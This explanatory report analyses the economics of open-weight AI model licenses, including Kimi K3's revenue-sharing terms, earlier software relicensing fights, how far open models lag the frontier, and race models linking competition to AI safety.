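A cloud company can earn money from K3 without paying Moonshot by renting out computers on which customers run the model. The customer then needs the license. A retailer that runs K3 for its own shopping assistant owes Moonshot no fee because it doesn't sell model access, and the cloud company keeps all of the rent.

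The legal distinction between renting out machines and selling access to K3 is less clear than it looks. Google offers templates that set up K3 with one click, so renting a machine feels much like buying access to the model. K3's license also requires a company like Google to get an agreement before using the model for "any commercial purpose", and Moonshot could argue that advertising hardware with a ready-made K3 template counts as one. Moonshot has had little reason to argue this, because every customer who runs K3 on Google's machines helps to spread the model.

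Most customers wouldn't save money this way. One of Google's setups for K3 uses 16 of Nvidia's B200 chips. If each chip rents for $5 an hour (an assumption, since prices vary with the contract), running the model all month costs:

16 × $5 × 730 hours = $58,400

Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which averages $6 per million for a customer that sends three tokens for every one it gets back. At that rate, $58,400 buys about 9.7 billion tokens, so a company that needs fewer than that each month is better off paying a host. Analysts told Reuters that few customers were likely to run K3 on their own infrastructure because of the computing costs.

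The clause therefore covers most of the market for K3, even though it doesn't restrict hardware rental. Small companies are also less shut out than some users feared, because they can rent the hardware. One commenter on Moonshot AI's download page argued that no company with less than $20 million in revenue could afford the hardware, which would cost about $1 million to buy. Renting it for a year would cost about $700,000 on the assumption above, and a company could rent it for a single month.

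### What 30 percent leaves for the host

How much a 30 percent share hurts a host depends on its computing costs. The table shows what remains from $100 of K3 sales under three assumed computing costs. The middle cost is in line with Wing VC's estimate of hosts' margins.

| Computing cost | Left without a share | Left after paying Moonshot $30 |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $60 | $30 |
| $57 | $43 | $13 |
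| $70 | $30 | $0 |

The host still has to pay its sales and support staff out of the amount in the last column. An efficient host can accept the deal, but an inefficient one would lose money on every sale. Large cloud companies may have an advantage because they buy chips in bulk and some design their own.

A host could instead raise its price. To earn as many dollars per request as before, it would have to charge about $143 ($100 / 0.7), regardless of its computing costs. But customers can also buy K3 from Moonshot at the original price, so a host can charge 43 percent more only if it offers something extra. Large clouds often do. For example, a bank may already have a contract with Amazon and keep its data there.

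Revenue sharing also makes it harder for hosts to cut prices. Suppose a host with computing costs of $57 lowers its price from $100 to $80. It would keep $23 without revenue sharing, but if it owes Moonshot 30 percent of its revenue, or $24, it loses $1.

K3's early prices fit this pattern. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven hosts offering the model on OpenRouter, most at exactly Moonshot's prices. The commenter on Moonshot AI's page who complained about hardware costs blamed the matching prices on the need for Moonshot's permission. That may be right, but hosts might also have copied Moonshot's prices because they didn't yet know their own costs.

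DeepSeek's R1 has an MIT license, so other companies can host it without paying DeepSeek and can undercut its price, but some have charged several times as much. In early 2025, DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while two American hosts, Together AI and Fireworks, charged about $7 and $8 per million tokens of either kind. Their customers paid the higher prices partly because many of them didn't want to send data to China.

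K3 is much more expensive than many models with MIT licenses. DeepSeek, for example, charged $0.28 and $0.42 for V3.2 when it came out in December 2025. But K3 has about four times as many weights and is much newer, so most of the difference probably isn't due to the license.

For Moonshot, a sale through a host brings in less than a direct one. If its computing costs are also $57, it keeps $43 of each $100 that it sells directly, compared with $30 from a host. Whether hosting deals pay off depends on how many of the host's customers would otherwise have bought from Moonshot:

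$30 / $43 ≈ 0.70

Moonshot gains from the deal as long as fewer than 70 percent of Amazon's business customers would otherwise have bought from it directly. Most of them would probably never have opened an account with a Chinese startup. Moonshot also ran short of computing capacity in July, and it earns nothing from requests it lacks the chips to serve. It could therefore accept much less than 30 percent and still be better off than without a deal.

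### Llama's hosts were already paying

Meta had revenue-sharing deals with companies that hosted Llama well before Moonshot asked for any. The deals came to light through an unrelated lawsuit, Kadrey v. Meta, in which a group of authors sued the company for training Llama on their books. In a filing that became public with fewer redactions in March 2025, the plaintiffs said that Meta "shares a percentage of the revenue" that hosts earn from Llama, TechCrunch reported.

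Less than a year earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had written that selling access to AI models wasn't Meta's business model. That can be true even if Meta took a share of revenue, because the amount was probably tiny compared with its advertising income. But the revenue sharing does show that Zuckerberg's 2023 plan to charge cloud companies had led to contracts.

The filing did not name the hosts or give the percentage, so it is unclear how much the 700 million clause contributed. Microsoft and Google were clearly over the threshold and needed Meta's permission. Smaller hosts such as Groq and Databricks also offered Llama, which the standard license allowed them to do for free. If any of them paid, it was for something else, such as early access to new models or engineering help.

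The Llama deals are still good evidence that large cloud companies will sign such deals. As far as is publicly known, Meta never had to sue one of these companies, and they kept offering new versions of Llama as Meta released them.

### Cursor and the missing name

Kimi K2.5's license requires much less than K3's, but Cursor, an American company known for its popular AI coding tool, still didn't follow the license's most obvious reading. In March 2026, Cursor released a model called Composer 2. The announcement described the training Cursor had done but didn't mention where the model came from. Within a day or so, a developer noticed that Cursor's software used an internal model name containing "kimi-k2p5".

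K2.5's license requires a product to display the model's name once it earns $20 million a month. Cursor was reportedly earning more than $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month. Some Moonshot employees complained publicly that Cursor was ignoring the license, then deleted their posts.

Cursor soon confirmed that it had built its model on Kimi. Lee Robinson, who works on developer education at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base, and that Cursor was following the license through its hosting partner's terms. Cofounder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start.

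Moonshot then congratulated Cursor. It said that Cursor was using K2.5 through Fireworks as part of an authorized commercial partnership.

If the partnership already covered Composer 2, Cursor may not have breached the license. A licensor can waive its own conditions in a separate contract, and Moonshot may have done so for customers of Fireworks. K2.5's public license has no such exception, but Moonshot later added one to K3's license for customers of certified hosts, which is much like the arrangement Cursor seems to have relied on.

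Alternatively, the employees who complained may have been right about the license, and Moonshot may have preferred a happy customer to a dispute. Cursor was excellent publicity for Kimi, and it was presumably paying Fireworks, which may have been paying Moonshot. A developer that wants its models to be widely used has little to gain from a dispute with one of their most successful users.

Whichever explanation is right, the public found out because a model name leaked. Cursor had trained K2.5 further and renamed it, and users could not easily have recognized it from its answers. A company more careful with its internal model names might have kept the secret much longer.

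### Small developers often drop the terms

Researchers have measured compliance on a large scale only among people who share models and code publicly. The best evidence is *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), in which James Jewitt and colleagues traced licenses from datasets to models to software projects. They collected data on 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models from Hugging Face and 140,000 projects from the code-sharing site GitHub, linked the projects to the models they used, and compared the licenses at each step.

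In 35.5 percent of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developer dropped the restrictive terms by choosing a permissive license. For example, someone might build a chatbot on a model whose license bans certain uses and then publish the whole project under the MIT License. A company that finds the project would see no sign of the ban.

The figure probably overstates how many developers broke a license. A project on GitHub often contains only the code that downloads a model, while the weights stay on Hugging Face under their original terms. The developer can put an MIT License on their own code, but other people may think it covers the model too.

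Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg found a similar drift among the models themselves in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). They used records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to trace fine-tuned models back to the models they were made from. The fine-tuned models tended to have more permissive licenses than the originals, often in violation of the original terms. This is harder to excuse, because a fine-tuned model usually does contain the original weights in altered form.

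Much of this noncompliance is probably carelessness. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt et al., 2026) examined models and datasets with permissive licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which mainly require people to include the license text and keep the copyright notice. It found that 95.8 percent of the 6,664 models checked lacked the required license text, and that only 5.75 percent of applications preserved a proper notice from the model they used. Hardly anyone has a motive to evade rules that take so little effort to follow, so most of these developers must have been unaware of them or not bothered.

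Small developers who drop a threshold clause when they redistribute a model are usually far below the threshold themselves, but they make it easier for a large company to get the model without seeing the license. This matters in court, where Moonshot would have to show that the company had agreed to the terms. It matters less in practice for a famous model like K3, because the people at Amazon who host it know who made it and can look up the license.

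### Who complies, and why

Companies that sell access to a model are the easiest to catch, because they have to advertise the model. A host has to use K3's name to attract people who want it, and Moonshot can find most of its hosts by looking at OpenRouter. This may be one reason the 2026 licenses concentrate on hosts. Devstral 2's license, by contrast, also forbids a large bank from using the model internally, which Mistral would almost never find out about.

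In that case, the bank's own legal department is the main enforcer of the license. Large companies commonly review the licenses of the software they use, and their customers and business partners may ask them to guarantee that they have the rights to it. An employee who wants to use Devstral 2 may need approval from a lawyer who has no interest in taking the risk. Many similar models are available under Apache 2.0, so the lawyer can simply say no, and the bank then complies with the license without paying Mistral.

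Large hosts also want help from a model's developer that doesn't come with the download. Google's engineers worked with Moonshot on running K3 efficiently, and a host that refused to pay would find it harder to get that kind of help with the next model. Amazon had more at stake. IT168's *月之暗面Kimi借助亚马逊云科技推进全球业务发展* (2026), a promotional article from before K3's release, describes a partnership in which Moonshot ran part of its service on Amazon's infrastructure and sold its models through Amazon's software marketplace. The two companies also planned joint products for banks, hospitals and manufacturers. If Amazon had refused to pay, it would have risked all of this to save a share of the revenue from one model.

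Moonshot needs the partnership too. It is preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, and The Next Web notes that sales through the largest clouds would make its revenue more attractive to investors. Its prospectus may be the first document to show how much hosts pay.

These reasons are much weaker for a host only slightly over the threshold. Suppose a private company with $25 million in yearly revenue starts offering K3 without contacting Moonshot. Moonshot could see the listing but not the company's accounts, so it couldn't easily tell this host from one that earns $15 million and owes nothing. Moonshot could ask, but K3's license doesn't require hosts below the threshold to register or report their revenue. MiniMax M3's license requires small commercial users to send a one-time notice, which at least gives MiniMax a list of companies to ask.

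## What happened when software makers used licenses against large companies?

Years before Moonshot asked cloud providers for a share of Kimi K3's revenue, several makers of free software used licenses to try to stop those providers from selling their programs as a service. The providers usually copied the last free version or built an imitation. Two of the best-known software makers later went back to an open-source license.

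### Why the licenses changed

Companies such as MongoDB, which makes a popular database, gave their programs away and earned money from customers who wanted support or a ready-made online service. Their open-source licenses allowed Amazon to sell the same service using the same program without paying them. MongoDB (2018) said it had spent about $300 million on research over the previous decade and complained that cloud vendors could "capture all of the value while contributing little back".

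Investors also wanted higher profits. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) counted about 18 projects that companies had moved from open-source licenses to more restrictive ones since 2018. A company can do this only if it controls the project and has the right to relicense outsiders' code. Contributors often grant that right in a written agreement.

The new terms apply only to later versions. Anyone may take the last free version, rename it and keep developing it. Programmers call the result a fork.

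### MongoDB: a license too costly to follow

Before October 2018, MongoDB used the AGPL, an open-source license. Under the AGPL, anyone who modifies a program and lets others use it over a network must publish the modified code. A cloud provider could comply by publishing its changes to the database while keeping the rest of its code secret.

MongoDB then wrote the Server Side Public License (SSPL), which goes much further. A company that offers the database as a service must publish all the software it uses to provide that service, including its programs for monitoring, backup, storage and hosting, according to MongoDB's *Server Side Public License FAQ*. The SSPL allows hosting, but Goodwin's *Moving Away From Open Source* (2024) points out that the burden is heavy enough to make many hosts ask for a commercial license instead. The SSPL has no size threshold, so a two-person hosting startup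 has the same duty as Amazon.

Amazon built an imitation, DocumentDB, instead of publishing its software or forking the database. Computer Weekly's *AWS pushes Mongo DB compatible alternative as licences change* reported that DocumentDB imitates the responses of MongoDB 3.6 so that customers can keep their existing tools. Amazon has to catch up whenever MongoDB adds a feature, so MongoDB kept an advantage that the other software makers lost.

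Foster (2026) notes in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* that no fork followed MongoDB's license change. One likely reason is that a fork would have stayed under the AGPL, so hosts would still have had to publish their modifications.

### Elastic: Amazon takes a copy

Elastic released Elasticsearch, a program for searching large collections of data, under the permissive Apache 2.0 license until February 3, 2021. It then offered users a choice between the SSPL and its own license, which forbids selling the program as a hosted service. The main reason Elastic gave for the change was a dispute with Amazon.

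Amazon launched a fork called OpenSearch about ten weeks later. It started from Elasticsearch 7.10.2, the last version with an Apache license, and kept that license. Few of the people who worked on OpenSearch knew the code well. Foster found only nine who had contributed to Elasticsearch in the year before the change, five of them Amazon employees.

A small team still kept the fork, OpenSearch, going. In its first year, seven Amazon employees wrote 80 percent of the lines added to its main code. In the year to September 2024, Amazon had 40 regular contributors, but their share of the added lines had fallen to 63 percent as more outsiders joined. Amazon then handed the project to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects for many companies.

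Elastic lost almost no outside help with its own program when it changed its license, because it had never had much. Foster found that Elastic's employees wrote about 95 percent of the new code both before and after the change.

### HashiCorp: the excluded companies were small

HashiCorp makes Terraform, which companies use to set up and manage their cloud services. In August 2023 it moved Terraform from an open-source license to the Business Source License. Most companies could keep using the program, but they could no longer use new versions to offer products that competed with HashiCorp's.

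The companies that led the resistance were much smaller than Amazon. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals backed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reverse its license change. When it didn't, they created a fork called OpenTofu 15 days after the change and put it under the Linux Foundation.

In its first year, the Terraform fork had 31 regular contributors from 11 organizations, none of whom had worked on Terraform before. Spacelift, which sells a service for managing Terraform, wrote more than half of the changed lines. HashiCorp's license therefore threatened small competitors most, although such a clause can also keep out a large cloud company. A license that restricted only companies above a certain size would have exempted Spacelift and perhaps given it less reason to pay for a fork.

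### Redis: the contributors leave

The database Redis depended much more on outside contributors. In the year before its license changed, 12 people from other companies made 54 percent of the commits (saved sets of changes to the code), while six Redis employees made 28 percent. The employees added far more lines of code, though a few very large changes inflated their total.

Redis, the company behind the program of the same name, promised in 2018 that the program would always stay under a permissive license. On March 20, 2024, the company replaced that license with a choice between the SSPL and its own license. Cloud providers then needed a financial agreement with the company to offer new versions, according to DBTA's *Redis and Open Source*, while many ordinary users could keep using the program as before.

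Eight days later, some of the program's main contributors launched a fork called Valkey with their employers' support. All the regular outside contributors, at companies such as Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, stopped working on Redis within months. Over the next year 52 people at 13 companies worked regularly on Valkey, and Foster found that 22 of them had contributed to Redis. Because of the new license, several of the companies it was meant to charge were now working together on a free competitor.

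### Did the licenses pay off?

The financial evidence is thin and shows little benefit. RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) covers MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, four listed companies that had restricted their licenses. Where earlier figures existed, revenue grew at about the same rate after each change as before it. MongoDB's market value rose enormously, Elastic's rose moderately and HashiCorp's fell. None of the four was profitable yet.

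These results can't show what would have happened under the old licenses. Amazon might have taken so many customers that growth slowed, in which case steady growth was a success. But a large gain from charging cloud providers should have appeared in at least some of the revenue figures, and RedMonk, which had three of the four companies as clients, found no such gain.

Usage is harder to measure, so Foster estimated it roughly from activity on GitHub, such as how often people bookmark a project. By that measure, the relicensed programs still have users but lost some to the forks. The shift was larger for OpenTofu and Valkey, which began under a neutral foundation, than for Amazon's OpenSearch.

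Elastic added the AGPL as a third license option in August 2024, and Redis did the same in May 2025. This made both programs open source again, and a cloud provider can host them if it publishes its modifications. MongoDB had abandoned the AGPL in 2018 because it thought cloud providers were testing the license's limits. By the time Elastic and Redis adopted it, Amazon already had a fork of each program under a more permissive license and had little reason to switch back.

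### Charging by the size of the company

Some software makers charge large companies for using a program, whether or not they resell it. Docker began doing this in August 2021 with Docker Desktop, a tool programmers use to run software in isolated packages called containers. A company needs a paid subscription if it has at least 250 employees or at least $10 million in yearly revenue, so a ten-person firm with $12 million in sales has to pay.

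Anaconda packages programming tools for data science and AI. Under its *Terms of Service*, a for-profit company can use the platform for free if it has no more than 200 employees and contractors, including those of its affiliates. A larger company must pay for every user, including automated systems and AI agents. Anaconda counts each anonymous package download as a separate user. Customers must keep records of their use and show them to Anaconda on request.

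These terms can cost a large company a lot. In 2024 the price started at $50 per user per month, according to Fisher and Rodríguez-Guerra Pedregal (2024), in *Anaconda’s 2024 terms of service changes*. For 1,000 users that comes to:

1,000 × $50 × 12 = $600,000 a year

Anaconda enforced its terms much more aggressively than any AI developer has enforced a model license. In August 2024 it sued the chipmaker Intel in Delaware for copyright infringement. Intel had paid for a license, and Anaconda alleged that it kept using the software after the license expired, as Brittain reported in *Intel sued for copyright infringement over AI software*. Anaconda also accused Intel of building the software into its own AI toolkit and distributing it. Intel responded that it had relied on Anaconda's description of the software as "always free".

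The case appears to have produced no final judgment. Anaconda won a small procedural victory in July 2025, when the judge refused to strike out its demand for statutory damages and lawyers' fees, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Anaconda, Inc. v. Intel Corporation* (2025). The judge found that leaving the demand in the complaint did Intel no harm, and Intel could still argue later that Anaconda had no right to the money. The suit is also an imperfect test of a size threshold because it concerns a former customer whose license ran out.

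Anaconda's dispute with Dell is a closer comparison. Anaconda sued in December 2024, alleging that thousands of Dell employees had used its products without a license for four years and that Dell had lied about how many. Bloomberg Law's *Dell Infringed AI Software for Four Years, Anaconda Says in Suit* (2024) reported that Anaconda's complaint described its licensing as "an honor system". But Anaconda didn't have to rely entirely on customers' honesty, because it runs the servers that supply the packages. According to the blog thehftguy's summary of the complaint, Anaconda cut off Dell's access, restored it when Dell seemed interested in buying a license, and cut it off again when Dell lost interest. Moonshot can't cut off a company that already has K3's weights.

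Airbus sued first, asking a court to declare that it owed Anaconda nothing. It argued that Anaconda's product was a collection of other people's free programs and that copyright didn't protect it. A cloud provider could make a similar argument about model weights. Airbus also said that Anaconda's demands had ranged from six figures to eight, which suggests that neither side knew what a missed license was worth.

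Anaconda's enforcement drove away users it later decided not to charge. Its March 2024 terms covered nonprofits and exempted universities only for teaching. Fisher and Rodríguez-Guerra Pedregal reported that research institutions had begun to receive legal demands, some with threats to bill them for past use. The two advised people to switch to Miniforge, a free installer that works nearly the same way and gets its packages from a community-run collection.

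A University of Vermont computing center did so, and VACC's *Conda transition* says centers at other institutions had made the same decision. Anaconda's co-founder Peter Wang later expressed regret. New terms in July 2025 made the platform free for eligible academic and nonprofit research organizations.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

An excluded company loses more when a model's license changes than when a program's does. Terraform's last free version worked just as well after the license change, and a few dozen programmers could keep it up to date. HashiCorp's license makes each version open source after four years, when many customers might still find it useful, but few would pay for a language model that old.

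A cloud provider that dislikes K3's terms can keep hosting Kimi K2.5, whose license requires only that large products display the model's name. But K3 came out just six months after K2.5, so customers who want the best Kimi model won't be satisfied with the old one for long.

The provider could try to improve K2.5, which is the closest equivalent to forking it. Cursor did this to make Composer 2, a model specialized for programming, and says it used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot had used to make K2.5. Amazon, by contrast, got all of Elasticsearch's existing features by copying the code, which cost almost nothing.

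Sharing the cost of training an AI model is also harder. Thirteen companies could each send improvements to Valkey, and its maintainers could combine them. A large training run needs thousands of chips working together on one model, so the companies would have to agree on a plan and pay for most of it before they had anything to use.

Model developers also have fewer outside contributors to lose. Moonshot trains its own models, so it can't lose half of its programmers' work over a restrictive license, as Redis did. In this respect it is more like Elastic or HashiCorp, whose employees wrote nearly all of their code.

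But customers can switch models more easily than databases. A company's programs may depend on thousands of commands written for MongoDB, and its records are stored in MongoDB's format, so Amazon had to build something that behaved like MongoDB. Many model hosts accept requests in the same format, so a customer may be able to switch by changing the model's name and retesting its prompts. If another developer has released a comparable model under the MIT License, a cloud provider can offer it at once, without the work that went into DocumentDB or OpenSearch.

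A software maker with a restrictive license can keep charging for the same program for years, as long as no fork or imitation is as good. But Moonshot can charge for K3 only until a free model is about as good, after which it needs a better model. A threshold clause therefore gives a developer that depends on the income a reason to keep up in the AI race.

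## Can a license change who is ahead in AI?

A company that can't use one model can still use its own models and any others it can get. The leading developers usually have a better model than the one whose license excludes them, so a threshold clause does little to hold them back. It can do more harm to a large company that is behind, unless that company finds a close substitute.

### What exclusion costs three companies

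The scores in this illustration are invented. A developer publishes a model that scores 90, under a license that is free for small companies and closed to large ones. A frontier developer has its own model that scores 100, a large company has one that scores 60, and a startup has one that scores 20. Each company uses the best model it can get:

usable capability = the higher of its own score and the licensed model's score

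| Company | Own model | License open to everyone | Large companies excluded | Cost of exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Large company | 60 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Startup | 20 | 90 | 90 | Not excluded |

The clause applies to the frontier developer but does not weaken it. The large company ends up 40 points behind the leader instead of 10, so the clause protects the strongest company from a rival with the money to challenge it. The startup reaches 90 with or without the clause, because its gain comes from the open weights.

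A substitute reduces the large company's loss. If another developer offers an MIT-licensed model that scores 85, the excluded company loses 5 points instead of 30. If the frontier developer sells access to its own model, the large company can buy that access and lose no capability, though it may pay more and have to accept a ban on building competing models.

### What the illustration leaves out

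A cloud company may want to sell a model even if it has a better one, because customers ask for it. If the license excluded the company, it would lose the revenue from those sales. A deal like the one Moonshot sought for Kimi K3 would cost the company up to 30 percent of that revenue.

A leader may also want a weaker model because it is cheaper or faster, so the leader's loss from exclusion, though small, is not always zero. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares the prices of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, against $6.12 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Interconnects' *How Chinese labs keep stride with the frontier* (2026) reports that some AI researchers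 were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and simple to work with.

Developers can also learn from published models how to build better ones. Moonshot AI reported that changes to K3's design, data and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computing power into ability. Part of that design belongs to a family of techniques that grew largely out of academic research. Researchers introduced one of them in late 2024, and by mid-2026 models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Nvidia used related designs, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. A leading company can adopt any of these ideas it doesn't already have and apply them with far more computing power than Moonshot has. K3's license doesn't prevent this, since it exempts internal use.

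Smaller rivals get more direct help. Thinking Machines, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model in July 2026. Interconnects judged it strong but clearly weaker than K3. A startup in that position could build on K3 instead of training a weaker model from scratch.

The clause may also help Moonshot. Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones, but until recently they also had fewer customers to serve, so they could use a larger share of it for training. When Amazon runs K3 on Amazon's chips, Moonshot earns money without giving up training capacity. A successful clause could therefore bring Moonshot closer to the leaders, although chip export controls make it harder for Moonshot to catch up.

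### How far behind are open-weight models?

The illustration assumes that the leader's own model is better than the one it could license. Several organizations have checked this by finding when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists one research group's estimates since 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that Zhipu released in June. Raschka calculated the newest figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

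| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of the best | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the best since January | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
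| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 percent on a public set of high-school mathematics problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98.7. On CAISI's private test of translating code between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the shorter estimates probably understate the gap.

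The lag also depends on when it is measured. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3, only because 29 more days had passed. All of these estimates compare released models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

A model that is only a few months behind can still do much worse on hard tasks. The British and American institutes' joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In another test, the models had to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

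### Which large companies have something better?

Kimi K3's clause covers OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that Interconnects ranked above Moonshot in July 2026, as well as Google and Meta, which ranked below it. A company's position relative to the best open-weight model can change within months. In May, Epoch AI's scores had put all four American companies ahead of K3's predecessor, Kimi K2.6. Google ranked behind Moonshot in July, but by the fall it had passed K3 with its Gemini 4 models.

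Zhipu's $10 billion threshold for GLM-5.3 covers fewer companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion, so the threshold very probably covers Anthropic too. Google and Anthropic have stronger models of their own, and Microsoft can sell OpenAI's models to its customers.

Llama 2's user threshold covered Google, which already had a better model, PaLM 2, and Snapchat, which had no comparable model. Llama's clause now puts hardly anyone at a disadvantage, because developers have released many better models under permissive licenses since Llama 4 came out in April 2025.

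Devstral 2's threshold also covers banks and retailers that have never trained a language model. These companies can buy access to closed models or download a free model, so exclusion probably does them little harm.

Amazon is the best real example of a large company in the middle. On the index that Raschka uses, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on December 3, K3.1 Pro scored 337, and Amazon's new open-weight model Ergo scored 323. If K3.1 Pro's license shut Amazon out completely, Amazon would lose 14 points and be about six months behind the leader instead of three. But Amazon also sells access to Claude, so its customers would still have the better model.

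### Most work doesn't need the best model

How much those 14 points matter depends on the job. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported in July 2026 that companies were using cheap models for routine coding, summaries and customer service and keeping expensive ones for their hardest problems. The five most-used models on OpenRouter that week were all open-weight and came from five different Chinese developers. One investor expected open models to eventually handle 95 percent of business requests.

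Because of this competition, a company loses little when a license excludes it from any single model. If it can't get GLM-5.3 on acceptable terms, it can often use a model from DeepSeek or Tencent for the same routine work. Brand and Lambert also point to Motif-3, a strong model for its size that came out under the MIT License in 2026. For the hardest work, the excluded company will probably want a closed model anyway.

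A few open-weight models stand out. Cloutier and colleagues argue that almost nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work in 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. Fewer free models can do this work, so a license has more force until a competitor catches up.

### Racing to the Precipice

Even a small change in who is ahead could matter if it affected how carefully the leaders work. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described mathematically how teams might behave in a race to build the first very powerful AI:

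1. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum called μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster.
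5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. It has no reason to cut corners as long as:

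(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ / e

The leader therefore sets its safety level at Δ / e, or at 1 if its lead is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the second team closes half the gap, the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. With the same enmity and a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can choose total safety.

The next table shows the chance of disaster that the paper's formulas give for teams with maximum enmity (e = 1), averaged over the teams' possible capabilities. The percentages show only the direction of each effect and aren't forecasts.

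| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, no team knows any capabilities, even its own | 50% | 80% |
| μ = 1, every team knows all of them | 67% | 83% |
| μ = 2, no team knows any capabilities, even its own | 0% | 60% |
| μ = 2, every team knows all of them | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, the top two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race. A higher μ makes the race safer because differences in skill then matter more and a team gains less by skimping on precautions.

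The surprising result is that knowing about rivals' capabilities increases the danger, because a leader who knows that a rival is close will take risks to stay ahead. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take such risks. Adding teams can then lower the danger when skill matters a lot, because a weak team is less likely to win.

On this account, only the gap between the two leading developers matters. In July those were Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither needed K3. Moonshot's license could have only indirectly affected how safely they worked, for example by helping Moonshot become one of the top two.

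Open weights could have a larger effect than the license clause. They let more teams compete and let everyone see exactly how good a developer's model is, and both would increase the danger in this race model. But a startup that builds on K3 starts months behind the leaders, so it isn't a serious contender to finish first unless it greatly improves K3.

### Would a narrower gap be more dangerous?

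Other researchers have changed the assumptions and reached different conclusions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the higher score always wins, even if its lead is slight, so a close second gains a lot from a small cut in safety. It gains less if a higher score only improves the odds of winning. Work that revisits the role of information, including *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, 2023), suggests that public knowledge of capabilities can be beneficial, at least early in a race.

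In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily in the background, but more slowly than a firm can race. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits. If the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold back out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

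Their formulas show when two equally advanced firms do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing forever. In the simplest case, where the yearly risk is the same however far the firms get ahead, it must be at least:

(1 − g) × (α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. If g is 0.6 and racing makes profits grow by 10 percent a year, the threshold is a 4 percent risk of disaster per year. Below that, the extra profit outweighs the risk for the firms. They count only their own lost profits, so they may keep racing when the rest of society would much rather they stopped.

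In the cautious equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races to catch up, while the leader may stop and wait. Helping the lagging firm could therefore shorten its race to catch up. Once the firms are level, both pause unless they are too far ahead of safety research, in which case both race. Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, find that secrecy can be safer.

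In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of several rival developers soon expressed support. But each company still has to worry that others will not slow down.

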